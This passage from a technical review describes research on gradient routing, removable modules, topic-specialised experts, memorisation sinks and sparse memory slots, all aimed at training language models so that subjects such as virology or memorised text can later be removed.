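In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount, a measure called leakage. When developers filter data instead, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because every text the filter misses has its full effect.

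Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow, and Spanish is easy to separate because languages already have some neurons of their own after ordinary training. Academic subjects mostly do not, so leakage might be higher for biology.

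### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to models with up to five billion weights. For each target subject, they added a small extra MLP, or module, to every layer instead of reserving existing neurons. Their most detailed experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

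A batch of virology text passes through both the main MLPs and the virology modules. It always changes the modules but changes the rest of the model only half the time. On a fifth of the general batches, the training process also switches on the modules for one subject, chosen at random, so the main model learns to work with or without them. To remove virology from the finished model, developers switch off the virology modules.

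The researchers scored each model by how far through its training an ordinary model had reached the same loss:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this loss / steps in its full training

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the edited model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training. Some of this ability would remain even if the removal were complete, because a model also learns from general text how scientific papers are written. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model that never saw the virology texts.

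By that standard, the modules worked well. With accurate labels, switching them off gave nearly the same results as training without the subject, and a single training run replaced five. Someone could also switch on the modules for several subjects at once, although the model had never trained that way. When only half of the training data had labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption.

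A simpler method did almost as well when the labels were complete. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. The adapters matched the modules, except that activating several adapters at once generally made the model worse.

The separation became clearer in larger models, where the ratio on removed subjects fell while the ratio on general text changed little. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at two and five billion weights. The five-billion-weight model with modules also scored unexpectedly high on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its training settings. They have not tested whether the separation survives post-training.

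Post-training could use similar masks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies them in reinforcement learning, with one adapter for wanted behaviour and another for unwanted. When a detector flags an attempt as unwanted, the first adapter does not change and the second receives a doubled update.

### Experts that follow topics

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts in standard models seldom correspond to subjects, even though they look like removable parts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, and the groups in a standard model included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A single medical article therefore uses experts from many groups.

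Their own model, EMO, makes all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts. Suppose that a network layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight. In a standard model, every token can use any of the 128, so an article of 1,000 tokens makes 8,000 selections and could easily involve them all. EMO first averages the router's preferences over the article's T tokens:

average preference for expert i = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i)

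The 32 experts with the highest averages form the article's pool, and each token uses eight experts from that pool. The other 96 experts are not trained on the article.

The pool makes it hard for an expert to specialise in prepositions. The word "of" in a medical article has to go to an expert in that article's pool, while the same word in a film review may have to go to a different expert. Experts that often share a pool do better by learning what the pool's documents have in common. In EMO, the groups of tokens corresponded to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews, although the documents had no topic labels.

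One expert is always active, and during training the size of the pool varies at random from document to document so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. Developers normally add a penalty that encourages equal use of all experts. If this penalty is calculated over only a few documents, it pushes each document to spread its tokens across many experts, which is the opposite of what EMO needs, so Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more documents at once.

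They trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion weights, of which about a billion are active for each token. These are the scores with all the experts available:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
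| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower than the standard model on four of the five measures, by up to 1.9 points, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching that model. It also scored lower on the same four measures in a shorter run on 130 billion tokens, so it probably performs slightly worse.

In return, EMO can work with far fewer experts. The researchers kept only the most relevant experts for each subject area in MMLU and MMLU-Pro. With 25 percent of the experts, EMO's score fell by about one point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5 percent, the drops were about three and 15 points. A few example questions were enough to identify the right experts.

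This shows that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the subject is separable. Even if the 32 best experts for physics can answer physics questions, the other 96 might still answer many of them. A test of separability would remove the 32 physics experts and check whether physics scores fall sharply while history scores stay about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could disable experts for sensitive subjects, but their main experiments only test keeping the relevant ones.

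Using document pools only at the end, for less than 5 percent of training, produced much of the effect, though using them throughout worked better. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with document pools. When limited to a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU. EMO, which had used pools throughout, lost 1.4 points.

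FlexOlmo, an earlier design than EMO, fixes the domains in advance. Wang and colleagues write that developers divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and code, train separate experts on each, and combine them into one model. The advantage is that everyone knows which experts belong to which domain. But someone has to label the data, many texts fit more than one domain, and the finished model adapts less easily to subjects nobody planned for.

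### Reserved neurons for memorised passages

Models also memorise passages that recur in their training data, and these can be hard to remove. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others that appeared 128 times each. When they switched off the neurons that seemed most responsible for the repeated stories, the model also got worse at predicting new stories. Memorised random strings of tokens were much easier to remove without this side effect.

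The same effect that draws unlabelled biology into reserved neurons makes separation harder here. A repeated story strongly activates the neurons that the model uses for stories in general, so those neurons change most when the model learns the story's exact wording. A random string has little in common with other text, so the model has less to reuse. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network, where gradient descent does not reach the solution that stores memorised text separately.

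The first method masked gradients so that repeated stories changed only reserved neurons and other stories changed only the rest. The general neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made the model worse overall. They also came to depend on the reserved neurons, which stayed active during training, so deleting the reserved neurons did further damage. Shilov and colleagues guard against this dependence by setting the reserved weights to zero while training on some of the other text.

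Ghosal and colleagues' own solution is the memorisation sink. In their small model, 70 percent of MLP neurons are active for every passage. The other 30 percent form a pool of sinks, and about a third of these are active for any given passage, the same ones each time it appears. Training on a passage can change both the general neurons and that passage's sinks.

The memorised wording collects in the sinks because it survives there longer. In the general neurons, training on other passages interferes with that wording and reinforces whatever the passages have in common. A sink is inactive for most other passages, so they can't change it. When the passage appears again, its sinks still predict much of the wording, so the remaining error is small and the general neurons learn little more of it. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

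Switching off the sinks in the small model raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. The small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text and repeated stories. Switching off the sinks in these models closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

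The removal is therefore only partial, and the larger models were trained on one and two billion tokens, very little for their size. The method also has to identify when a passage is a repeat. It still worked when 10 percent of the repeats were mislabelled, but it worked much less well at 50 percent.

### New facts in a few memory slots

Separate storage might also protect old knowledge when a model learns something new. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced the MLP in one of its 22 network layers with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, four lookups retrieve the 32 slots whose keys match best, and the memory adds up their values.

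Even such a sparse memory forgets if training changes every slot it uses, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

score of slot i = (uses of slot i in this batch / all slot uses in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of ordinary comparison batches, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those that used slot i. A slot used in all 1,000 has a logarithm of zero, so it scores zero however often the new batch uses it. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

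The researchers used sparse memory fine-tuning to teach the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each as a batch of paraphrases, changing 500 slots at a time. They compared this with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and with LoRA. At a similar level of learning, the score on Natural Questions, a separate test of general knowledge, fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning.

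The methods used different optimisers because Lin and colleagues chose the one that worked best for each. This may exaggerate the contrast, but they report that sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser. Choosing the right slots also mattered, because changing every slot that a batch used caused more forgetting without much more learning.

Each fact involved many slots, and its paraphrases and the question about it typically had 100 to 500 in common. The name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* had 169 such slots, but changing 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly. This recalls French's finding that networks forget less when each item activates fewer units. The method reduces overlap but does not eliminate it, and some forgetting remains.

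In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory slots to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and report that it learned new facts with little forgetting. Developers may therefore be able to use this method without training a new model from scratch.

Sparse memory would also suit the test for training-order layers described earlier, in which researchers subtract the changes from one stage of training but keep those from later stages. If they recorded which slots changed during training on each fact, they could reverse the changes for one fact and check whether facts learned later survive, which low forgetting alone doesn't show.

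### Separation after ordinary training

Most existing models had no such training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge into removable experts in three mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, they added eight experts to each network layer, copied from the experts that the model used more for biosecurity texts than for general texts. In further training, biosecurity texts could change only the new experts and general texts only the old ones, and an extra penalty steered each kind of text to its own experts.

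The move was incomplete, and the older parts of the model still held much of the biology. The model originally scored 83.2 percent on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25. Removing the new experts lowered this to 62.9, so about two-thirds of the score above guessing remained. The researchers then treated the remaining weights with RMU, which lowered the score to 32.4. Putting the new experts back raised it to 80.8, so those experts held or gave access to a great deal of biology.

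The reduced model still held some of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it on general instructions that excluded life-science material, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0. The score rose only to 42.8 when they kept the new experts attached during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, presumably because those experts absorbed most of the biology-related changes. Before fine-tuning, removing the experts also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects.

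Where researchers have compared the two, separating knowledge from the start of training worked better than separating it later. EMO's document pools were more effective when they were in place throughout training, and biology knowledge returned much more slowly after gradient masking than after RMU. The experiments with training from scratch show that ordinary transformers can store a subject separately. Shilov and colleagues used a standard design and changed only how texts affected the weights. EMO and its comparison model had the same design and data, but only EMO's experts formed groups that were useful on their own. At the sizes tested, then, the usual mixing of subjects results from the training method. Separation has drawbacks and does not improve prediction, so ordinary training does not favor it.

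A better training method could not make every subject removable without weakening others. Even the model that never saw Wikipedia's biology articles was worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, because knowledge of biology helps with all three.
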